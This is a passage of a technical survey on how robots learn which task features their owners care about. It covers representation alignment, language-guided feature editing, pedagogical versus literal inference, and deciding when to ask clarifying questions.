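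Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each, and the researchers trained one encoder on all the answers. To test it, they collected 100 preference comparisons from each participant. The encoder's embeddings predicted the two relevant features, distance from the table and from the laptop, about twice as accurately as a random encoder's. The encoder also improved predictions of people's preferences, including those of a participant whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. One household could therefore benefit from other people's answers.

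The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when both features differed, and some changed their judgement when they saw the movements from another angle. The researchers had told everyone which two features to consider. The study therefore shows that an encoder can recover features that people have in mind, but it is weaker evidence that the questions reveal features nobody has mentioned.

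### Aligning an image encoder with preferences

The tests of SIRL used measured positions, but a robot that follows goal images has to find the relevant features in pixels. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a person's rankings of videos to adjust an existing image encoder, a method called RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning).

1. The person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
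2. The program assumes that the middle video resembles the best one more than the worst video does, and trains the encoder to agree. If the middle and worst videos are at distances of 1 and 3 from the best, the encoder gives this ordering a probability of e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 88%.
3. The robot's reward is how closely its own frames match those of a preferred video in the adjusted embedding. A method called *optimal transport* finds the cheapest way to match the two sets of frames, so the videos don't have to run at the same speed.

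One simulated test shows why distance to a goal image can be a poor reward. The robot had to push objects to a goal area without entering a forbidden zone. When it pushed objects through the zone, RAPL's reward stayed low, but a reward based on embedding distance to the goal image rose because the scene looked increasingly like the goal.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to push objects to the goal area together instead of one at a time. After 150 rankings by a simulated person, the robot succeeded in about 70% of trials with RAPL, roughly the same as with the true reward. It succeeded in at most about 10% with the other rewards, including one that used R3M's embeddings without adjustment. With only 25 rankings, RAPL's success rate was about 45%.

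The real-robot tests concerned preferences about how to handle objects. The person wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, and grasp a bag of chips by its edge. A photograph of the fork in the bowl would not show how the robot had held it. The researchers trained RAPL on 20 human rankings per task, used its reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, and fine-tuned the robot's policy on them. The table shows how often the person approved of the result in 15 trials per task. "Direct reward" is a network that learned from human rankings to score images, without first aligning the encoder.

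| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | Policy trained on 100 human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Bag | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

A difference of 10 percentage points is only one or two trials, so the table doesn't show that RAPL is better than using 100 human rankings. But the robot improved on all three tasks with RAPL, which used a fifth as many rankings. This matters because Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task.

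RAPL's rankings reflect one preference, so an encoder it has adjusted for the cup's handle may drop details that the next task needs. SIRL's encoder should be easier to reuse because its similarity questions are meant to cover whatever a person might care about, but it needed far more answers.

### Editing the list of features in words

The owner may be able to name the missing feature directly, as in "Don't spill coffee on my laptop," whereas a detour around the laptop could have several explanations. ALGAE (adaptive language-guided abstraction from contrastive explanations), a 2024 method from Peng, Li and colleagues, uses a language model to propose features missing from the robot's list. It alternates between adding a feature and learning new weights from demonstrations. It never removes features, so a mistaken or outdated one stays on the list.

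*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which can make three kinds of edit after each typed correction.

1. **Add:** The language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, judges whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it.
2. **Generalise:** The model infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features to fit it. For example, distance from the laptop becomes distance from all electronic devices.
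3. **Mask:** The model considers each feature in turn and removes those that are irrelevant to the task.

The model should broaden a newly added feature before deciding which features to remove. The robot then learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

The first experiment compared FLEX with three other methods in seven scenarios on a two-dimensional grid. Each scenario needed a different combination of edits. In one, the robot's features were its distances from the goal and the fridge, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot had to add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and remove the fridge. Among the other methods, "mask only" starts with a long list of features and removes those that seem irrelevant, and "single prompt" has the language model rewrite the whole list at once. The scores are average rewards, from 0 for the worst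 possible path to 1 for the best.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | Mask only | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

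ALGAE matched FLEX when the robot only needed a new feature, but fell behind when the robot also had to broaden or remove one. The single prompt used the same language model as FLEX, so its uneven scores suggest that dividing the work into three steps helps. But FLEX's developers built the scenarios around its three edits, which favours their method. The scores also don't measure how often ordinary corrections need each edit.

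In a separate test of 105 trials, the adding edit was wrong in 9, the generalising edit in 6 and the masking edit in 4. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would lead to at least one wrong edit. Later corrections can repair some of these wrong edits.

A second experiment used sequences of five corrections for a simulated arm. In one, the user mistakenly told the robot to carry the coffee near a bowl, then told it to protect a laptop, and then withdrew the instruction about the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lay in almost the same place as the laptop. The robot had no feature for the phone but avoided it along with the laptop, so the user had nothing to correct. The missing feature became apparent only in the fifth scene, where the laptop was gone. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its high score in later scenes, while the other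 methods did worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for completing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Compared with the mask-only method, the difference was significant only for understanding intent. The researchers kept participants away from the physical robot because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. They later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. This shows that the method can handle real people's wording and real demonstrations, but nobody tested it with people correcting a physical robot as it worked.

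The participants also had less to work out than an owner would at home, because the researchers had chosen the preference for them and they saw the desired path beside the robot's current one. FLEX received a written description of the scene that included the position and properties of every object. A robot with only a photograph would not have that description.

FLEX also uses words only to decide which features matter, not how much. After "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot may leave its list of features unchanged because the right one is already there. It would need another demonstration to learn that the owner wants more distance. The experiments involved slow movements of rigid objects, and some features of cloth or fast motion may be hard to put into words. An owner may also find it easier to demonstrate how tightly to hold a full paper cup than to describe it.

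## Teachers who choose their examples and learners who allow for it

An owner who demonstrates a task to teach a robot often does it differently from one who is just getting it done, and the same goes for taking photographs. If the owner switches the lamp off before taking the picture, that may be a deliberate hint that the lamp doesn't matter. A robot that expects hints can also draw an inference from a picture with the lamp on, because the owner could have switched it off and didn't. A *pragmatic learner* assumes that the teacher chose the examples to be informative, while a *literal learner* only checks which tasks the examples fit.

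### Reading something into the choice of photograph

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of teaching with two equations. A teacher who knows the right hypothesis *h* picks examples *d* in proportion to how strongly a learner would then believe *h*:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)ᵅ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α is how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. The learner applies Bayes' rule to that choice:

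P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) P(*h*).

Choosing examples this way is called *pedagogical sampling*. Random sampling is the special case α = 0, where the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

Suppose the robot considers two tasks equally likely: "mug position", and "mug position and lamp on". The owner can send one of two photographs of the mug on coaster 3, one with the lamp on and one with it off. The table shows one round of reasoning with α = 1.

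| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot: probability that only the mug matters | 1/2 | 1 |
| Literal robot: probability that the lamp matters too | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance that an owner who cares only about the mug sends it | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that an owner who also wants the lamp on sends it | 1 | 0 |
| Pragmatic robot: probability that only the mug matters | 1/4 | 1 |
| Pragmatic robot: probability that the lamp matters too | 3/4 | 0 |

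The lit photograph fits both tasks, so the literal robot still gives each a probability of one half. An owner who cares only about the mug gives the dark photograph a weight of 1 and the lit one a weight of 1/2, so they choose them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, as the third row shows. An owner who wants the lamp on must choose the lit photograph. That photograph is therefore three times as likely to come from the second owner, and the pragmatic robot raises its probability that the lamp matters to three quarters.

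An owner who expects a pragmatic robot has even more reason to avoid the lit photograph. A robot that expects this raises its probability that the lamp matters to 5/6 after a second round and 7/8 after a third. The full model repeats the calculation until the probability converges, and in this example one lit photograph then makes the robot certain that the lamp matters.

The inference is wrong if the lamp just happened to be on. Suppose the owner cares only about the mug and takes a picture on each of four evenings without thinking about the lamp. A robot that does one round of reasoning per picture triples the odds each time and ends up at 81 to 1 in favour of a requirement that doesn't exist. The literal robot stays at even odds.

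### How people choose and interpret examples

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner guesses the rectangle. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. The 18 students who taught did this. After correction for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were close to the edge.

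Students who saw two points inside an unknown rectangle and heard that a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with the points in the corners. Students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing the rectangle, showed no such pattern. When one point was inside and one outside, only students who had already played the teacher put the inside point in a corner, which suggests that practice at teaching helps people interpret a teacher's examples.

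In a second experiment, 28 people chose three lines from a set of 27 to convey how long the lines typically were. Random draws would mostly have produced three medium lines, but nearly half of the teachers chose a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three lines and judged which new ones belonged. The experimenters varied how they chose the lines and what they told the learners about it. Learners generalised most narrowly when the lines were random but they believed a teacher had picked them. They thought the narrow spread of a random draw was deliberate, which is the same mistake the pragmatic robot made with the lamp.

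### The fewest photographs that settle the task

*Machine teaching* is the problem of finding the smallest set of examples from which a particular learner will reach the right answer. If the owner cares only about the mug's position and the robot is a literal learner that reasons with relevance masks, the smallest set is two photographs that share the mug's position and nothing else.

If the robot also allows for owners who accept only some values of a feature, the smallest set grows to seven photographs. Four successes can show all four values of every nuisance feature, for example with the plate on a different mat each time. Three failures, with the mug on coasters 1, 2 and 4, then rule out those coasters. A pragmatic robot could do without the failures, since an owner who also accepted coaster 1 would have shown it in one of the four successes. The reduction is similar in the rectangle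 game. Shafto and colleagues calculate that a learner normally needs six particular points to be completely certain, four just outside the edges and two in opposite corners, but can draw a strong conclusion from two if it knows that a teacher is helping.

A minimal set of examples works only for the learner the teacher has in mind. If the robot also records the wallpaper, which the owner never thought of changing, the two photographs leave three masks possible instead of one. *Show or Tell?* describes a cooperative game in which teacher and learner didn't always perceive the same things. The mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. This somewhat supports using photographs when the robot's features differ from the owner's, but the photographs would probably have to vary more than those in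 the minimal set.

### Showing a task instead of just doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), extended the teaching model from single examples to sequences of actions. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goal locations. Half had to reach the goal they were told about. The others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did.

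Suppose the goal is in the top right corner and another possible goal is in the bottom right. A route that goes right and then up looks for a long time as if it leads to the bottom goal, while one that goes up and then right doesn't. For the two goals where the route made a difference, people who were showing took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved more, perhaps to make it look as though they were heading straight for it.

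The second experiment, with 58 people, is closer to the problem of inferring which features matter. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe, and they earned points for reaching a goal tile. The showing group was also told that another person would watch their path and then have to cross a different grid.

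They took detours to walk on safe colours, and some looped back and forth over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. After reaching their first coloured tile, they spent 87% of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82%. They didn't earn fewer points, so teaching had almost no downside in this game. Owners may teach less when it takes some effort, such as switching off a lamp and walking back to the table.

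Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It still recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing paths. A learner can therefore benefit from good teaching without assuming that it is being taught.

A pragmatic learner tries to infer more from the same behaviour. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how a demonstration can separate the essential parts of an action from the incidental ones. Pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on a special meaning, but only if the teacher and the learner both understand that the teacher is trying to convey something.

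### Teaching as part of a shared task

Owners usually teach a robot only as far as it helps get a task done, such as laying the table. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as well as possible alone. The paper proves that this is not always the best strategy, because the human may do better by choosing an action that would be slightly worse for a human acting alone but gives the robot more information about the reward.

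The best strategies are hard to compute because the human's choice depends on what the robot will infer, and the robot's inference depends on what it expects the human to choose. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) find a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other. The human is noisily rational, with reliability β, and judges each action by how well the team can expect to do afterward. The robot interprets the human's action on that assumption, then chooses its own best action.

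Their example is a kitchen in which the human wants soup and the robot initially expects salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot doesn't work out from this that the dish is soup. A pragmatic robot that sees the same behavior reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add the spinach, and it helps make soup.

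With four recipes and no initial preference among them, simulated teams cooked the right dish this often:

| Reliability of the human | Human ignores what the robot infers | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These humans were simulated and followed the robot's model of them exactly, so the table shows how much a team could gain if people behaved that way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves larger versions of the cooking game and finds that the solution again includes teaching, though no one built it in.

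Even two perfect reasoners can misunderstand each other if they settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues describe a red and a blue button that a person can use to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does reversing them, as long as both sides do it. Leaving the plate out of a hand-drawn goal is ambiguous for the same reason. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) adds that if the teacher always takes the single best action for each goal, two goals may share the same action, and the learner can't tell which goal the teacher meant.

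### Artificial teachers and learners

Teaching can also help when both sides are learning programs. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, used two simulated robot arms and three blocks, with 35 possible arrangements as goals. Suppose the green and red blocks are side by side and the teacher wants the blue block next to the green one. The teacher can make this goal clear by moving the green block to the blue one, whereas moving the blue block over would also bring it close to the red one and leave the goal unclear.

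The researchers produced this behaviour with a simple addition to the reward. After each successful attempt, the teacher used its own policy and Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its movement, and earned an extra point if that was the goal it had pursued. When two goals could look alike, this teacher gave the same demonstration for both goals 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a teacher without the extra reward.

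They called a learner pragmatic if it received the same kind of reward for recognising the goals of its own movements. It had no model of the teacher and didn't infer why the teacher had chosen a demonstration, so "self-testing" is a clearer name. The table shows how often learners inferred the teacher's goal and how often they could reach the goals themselves, after 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

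| Teacher and learner | Inferred, 100 | Reached, 100 | Inferred, 1,000 | Reached, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Only the learner self-testing | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Only the teacher self-testing | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Both self-testing | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

The benefit was largest with few demonstrations, but even 100 per goal is far more than an owner would give. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, feedback that a photograph can't provide.

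*Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), a companion paper, used instructions instead of movements. There were three blocks, one plain red, one plain blue and one striped blue, and the teacher could mention only one property of each. "Put the blue block next to the red one" fits two goals, but replacing "blue" with "striped" leaves only one. Some teachers had a habit, such as usually referring to colour. A learner that adjusted its expectations after each misunderstanding learned the habit and did nearly as well as with a teacher who always chose unambiguous instructions. A learner with fixed expectations did not benefit from the habit.

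### When the robot takes an ordinary person for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, object to this apparent case for pragmatic robots because a robot often can't know whether a person is teaching. They prove that, in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher does at least as much damage as taking a teacher literally.

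The proof compares four pairings and takes three steps.

1. A pragmatic robot gives the best possible response to a teaching human, so with that human it does at least as well as a literal robot.
2. Teaching means choosing actions that help a literal robot, so a literal robot does at least as well with a teaching human as with an ordinary one.
3. A literal robot gives the best possible response to an ordinary human, so with that human it does at least as well as a pragmatic robot.

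The two photographs show how large the differences are. Suppose an ordinary owner always leaves the lamp on, and a teaching owner chooses as in the earlier table. Let the error be (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the robot assigns to the owner's real task, averaged over the two tasks.

| Robot | Owner | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 0.125 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.167 |
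| Literal | Ordinary | 0.250 |
| Pragmatic | Ordinary | 0.313 |

In the last row, the robot gives the real task a probability of 1/4 if only the mug matters and 3/4 if the lamp matters too. The errors are 0.5625 and 0.0625, which average 0.313.

The second step assumes that people's teaching helps a literal robot, which may not always be true. An owner might push the plate around to show that its position is irrelevant, but a robot that treats effort as a sign of importance, like the planner of Zandonati and colleagues, would infer that the position matters.

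Milli and Dragan tested the argument on the coloured-tile paths from *Showing versus Doing*. They used the settings that best matched people's behaviour, and measured how often each robot picked the right one of the eight reward functions. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with ordinary people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with teachers, which contradicts the first step. That second difference was not statistically significant, so the data show that the pragmatic robot's expected advantage failed to appear, but not that a literal robot is better for teachers.

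The likely cause is that people don't teach the way the model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways, which the literal robot seems to tolerate better.

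### Whether a better model of people would help

One obvious remedy is to give the robot a more accurate model of the person, but this does not always help it infer the rewards. Shafto and colleagues suggest inferring α, and so how helpful a teacher is, from the examples. Milli and Dragan tried a similar approach, with a model in which each action can be either teaching or ordinary behaviour. An even mixture predicted the teachers' paths far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring the rewards.

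They explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, which also works for photographs. Suppose owners who care only about the mug send two pictures with the lamp off and one with it on. Owners who also want the lamp on send two ordinary lit pictures and four close-ups of the lit lamp. Model A correctly expects lamp owners to send close-ups two thirds of the time, while Model B expects close-ups only one third of the time. The nine choices are therefore four times as probable under Model A as under Model B. Only the three ordinary lit pictures are ambiguous. For these, Model A gives the two tasks even odds, while Model B gives the lamp task a probability of two thirds, which matches the two out of three that came from lamp owners. If the robot guesses in proportion to its probabilities, its chance of getting all nine tasks right is 12.5% with Model A and 14.8% with Model B.

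Model B does better only because the robot starts by treating the two tasks as equally likely, although six of the nine pictures came from lamp owners. If it started with a probability of two thirds for the lamp task, Model A would score 14.8% and Model B 12.8%. The example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but here the robot could also fix the problem by learning how common each task is.

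The learner that adapted to its teacher's habits is more encouraging. However, its teachers were programs with fixed habits, and it was told after every attempt whether communication had succeeded.

Teachers can also be wrong about what the robot has learned. Fisac and colleagues assume in their model that the human can tell roughly what the robot currently believes. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and compares when each robot learned with when it appeared to learn. In some studies the robot learned nothing during the session, but its scripted gaze and responses still led people to exaggerate their movements and change their timing. In others the robot learned only after the session, and people who couldn't see what it knew tended to give repetitive demonstrations.

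The review is preliminary and doesn't compare literal and pragmatic robots, but it suggests another way for pragmatic inference to fail. Suppose the owner sends a dark photograph on Monday, assumes the robot has learned that the lamp is irrelevant, and leaves the lamp on in Tuesday's photograph. If the robot never processed Monday's photograph, it will take Tuesday's as a hint that the lamp matters, even though the owner was teaching carefully.

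### When each assumption is safer

The proof doesn't rule out pragmatic robots, since the best of the four pairings is still a pragmatic robot with a person who is teaching. With the errors in the table above, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if the probability that the person is teaching is over 60%. A robot that knew this probability and used it could do better than either robot. At exactly 60%, it would give the lamp a probability of 62.5% after a lit photograph, and its average error would be 0.188, compared with 0.2 for each of the other two. But this small gain requires the model of teaching to be right, and in the tile experiment it wasn't.

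A literal reading suits old camera frames or recordings of someone doing housework, because nobody chose them for the robot. A pragmatic reading is more reasonable if the owner set up the photographs for the robot, knows which features the robot considers, and can see what it has inferred so far. Even then, some people asked to teach will act as if they were not teaching.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach. A literal robot may be easier to teach because its rule is simple enough to explain to an owner. The rule is that whatever stays the same in all the photographs might be part of the task. An owner who knows this will switch the lamp off for one photograph, and the robot will then correctly conclude that the lamp is not part of the task, without guessing at the owner's intentions.

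Both robots interpret a dark photograph the same way. They disagree only about a lit one, where the pragmatic robot draws a conclusion from something the owner didn't do. People leave things undone for many reasons besides teaching, so this conclusion can be wrong. After four lit photographs, the literal robot is still at even odds and has good reason to ask about the lamp, while the pragmatic robot is 99% sure and probably won't ask.

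## Asking the person which features matter

If a robot thinks the lamp is as likely to matter as not, it can ask its owner. But the owner won't answer questions all day, so the robot has to find the most useful question and decide whether it is worth interrupting them for.

### How much an answer is worth in bits

Suppose two photographs have left 7 masks, which mark at least one of mug position, mug orientation and lamp setting. If the robot considers them equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the average amount by which the answer reduces this entropy:

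EIG = H(*q*) − Σ P(*a*) H(*q* | *a*),

where H(*q*) is the present entropy over masks, the sum runs over the possible answers *a*, and H(*q* | *a*) is the entropy that remains after answer *a*.

The question "Does the lamp matter?" splits the seven masks 4 to 3. A yes leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty and a no leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The weighted average is 1.82 bits, down from log₂ 7 = 2.81, so the question yields 0.985 bits. Asking about the mug's orientation yields the same amount. Asking about the curtain yields nothing, because the answer can already be inferred from the photographs. "Is the mug's position the only thing that matters?" splits the masks 1 to 6 and yields only 0.59 bits.

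The robot can also ask with a picture, for example by showing the owner the photographed table with the lamp dimmed. When most features probably don't matter, the robot learns more by changing many of them at once. Suppose each of 20 background details has a 3% chance of mattering. The owner's answer yields 0.19 bits if the picture changes one detail and 0.99 bits if it changes all 20, because the owner has a 54% chance of accepting the second picture, which would show that none of the 20 details matters.

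These figures depend on the owner answering correctly, and some questions are easier to answer than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, studied requests such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. Their program asks about the visual attribute with the highest information gain. If two attributes tie, it picks the one that people remember more easily, based on a survey of 1,200 people. In that survey, text and colour generally ranked high, and size and material generally ranked low.

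One question led to the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model worded its own question freely and 73.7% when the model chose a single attribute itself. The test used only scenes in which one well-chosen question was enough. Neither of the other methods used information gain or the memory ranking, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

### When asking isn't worth the interruption

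Information gain does not account for what the robot will do with the answer. If the lamp is already on, as in the photographs, the robot can satisfy all 7 masks by putting the mug on coaster 3 with its handle in the photographed direction. The lamp question still yields 0.985 bits, but it is useless because neither answer would change the robot's action.

The *value of information* measures the improvement in the robot's decision instead. If *R*(*x*) is the expected reward of action *x*, and *R*(*x* | *a*) is its expected reward after answer *a*, the robot should ask when

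Σ P(*a*) maxₓ *R*(*x* | *a*) − *c* > maxₓ *R*(*x*),

where *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose the lamp is off, failing the task has a penalty of 1, and switching the lamp on has a penalty of 0.1 because it disturbs someone. Without an answer, the robot should switch it on, since the task would fail with probability 4/7 if the lamp stayed off. With an answer, the robot would switch it on only when necessary, for an average penalty of 0.057, so the answer is worth 0.043. If someone is asleep in the room and switching the lamp on has a penalty of 0.3, the answer is worth 0.129. A robot that assigns a penalty of 0.05 to interrupting the person should ask only in the second case.

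*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model assistants. Its method, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates how the user would answer a clarifying question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The paper also shows that information gain is the special case of value of information in which the only reward is certainty about the user's intent.

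In a simulated household with over 230 objects, the assistant had to cook meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

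On a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, versions that used information gain or an entropy threshold gave answers of similar quality but asked the user 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when built on GPT-5.4-mini. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when set to think longer, and their answers didn't consistently improve. All these tests used simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

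A system can also learn what matters to a person by acting and letting them correct it. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and relied on their corrections. A household robot could likewise put the mug down and see whether the owner objects, but it shouldn't do this with anything it might break.

Looking again may take even less effort than asking. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes unclear intentions from incomplete views, which the robot can resolve by moving its camera. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person helping with several tasks. An agent that searches for the information itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, while one that asks can do other work as it waits for the answer.

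A test score can also penalize questions. *PACT* (2026) divides the share of steps on which a robot helps correctly by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.80, while one that is right 95% of the time but asks every fourth step scores 0.95/1.25 = 0.76. The score counts all mistakes equally, so this ranking would make little sense if the first robot's extra mistakes were broken mugs.

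### Showing the person an altered failure

A real kitchen has too many features for the robot to ask about each one. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses the robot's failures to choose which one to ask about. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes while fetching a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position caused it.

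1. The owner demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed.
2. A program edits the picture of that scene, changing or removing objects, and looks for the fewest changes that would make the robot's existing policy act as the owner did. Here, it finds that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug.
3. The owner compares the failure with this imagined success and says whether the mug's material should matter.
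4. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with mugs of every other material, keeps the actions the same, and trains the policy on the copies.

The last step is data augmentation, but the owner decides what to vary instead of the designer.

Twenty people tried this on 12 simulated tasks each. The tasks involved moving to a coloured goal, unlocking a door to reach one, or placing objects with a robot arm. Participants identified the feature that caused a failure significantly more accurately when they saw the altered version than when they saw only the failure (p < 0.001 for each kind of task). The benefit was largest with the robot arm, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Participants saw the failure alone first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

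The participants also had to judge whether the feature mattered to the task. When it did, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly rejected the altered version 79% of the time. The other 21% of answers could do a lot of damage, because the program would then train the robot to treat every colour as equally good.

The study didn't test the whole procedure, because a program supplied the demonstrations and the researchers told participants what the task was. The method also needs a list of features and an image editor that can change each one separately. Peng and colleagues searched every possible edit, which would be impractical in a cluttered home.

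### Asking in ordinary language

*Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) presents AmbResVLM, a vision-language model that generates questions about instructions instead of failures. The model has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on pictures paired with clear and ambiguous tasks. Given "place the cup on the tray" and a picture with two cups, it should flag the task as ambiguous, generate a question about which cup the person means, and use the reply to mark the right one in the picture.

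The researchers combined AmbResVLM with a policy that had learned each of three tasks from five demonstrations on a real robot. The baseline used the same policy without asking the person anything. It picked the object that looked most like the one in the demonstrations, using an image encoder called DINO and a program that outlines objects. AmbResVLM raised average success from 69.6% to 97.1%. The table averages the three tasks, with 60 trials per method in each row.

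| Scene | Baseline | AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
| No similar objects | 97% | 98% |
| Other objects of the same colour | 95% | 98% |
| Other objects of the same kind | 77% | 95% |
| Person wants a different object from the one demonstrated | 10% | 97% |

The last row accounts for nearly four fifths of the gain. In those trials, the person might want the yellow cup after demonstrations with the blue one, and the baseline had no way to detect this. The result shows how much the person's answer can help, but it doesn't show that the robot could identify when it needed one.

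A separate test suggests that it didn't. Half of the test instructions were ambiguous, so a robot that always asked would have an F1 score of 0.67, from a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1. AmbResVLM scored 0.68 on simulated scenes and 0.59 on photographs of real rooms. On the photographs, its precision of 0.48 and recall of 0.78 imply that it asked questions for roughly 85% of the clear instructions and 78% of the ambiguous ones. KnowNo, an earlier method that received a correct list of the objects, did about as well. Chisari and colleagues note that unnecessary questions prevent failures but require extra effort from the user.

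A robot may understand what the person means but be unable to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) therefore lets the robot choose further training as well as acting or asking. In simulated tests, asking improved results when the instruction was ambiguous, as in "just put the cup away", and further training improved them again.

### Asking about what the person taught badly

If the plate's position varies across an owner's photographs, the robot infers that the position doesn't matter. But when a person demonstrates a task, a feature may vary only because they were concentrating on something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The distance may be unimportant, or the person may have found it hard to control everything at once.

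A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. For each remaining feature, the robot compares how much it varies across the person's demonstrations with how much it varies when simulated demonstrators attend to it or ignore it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

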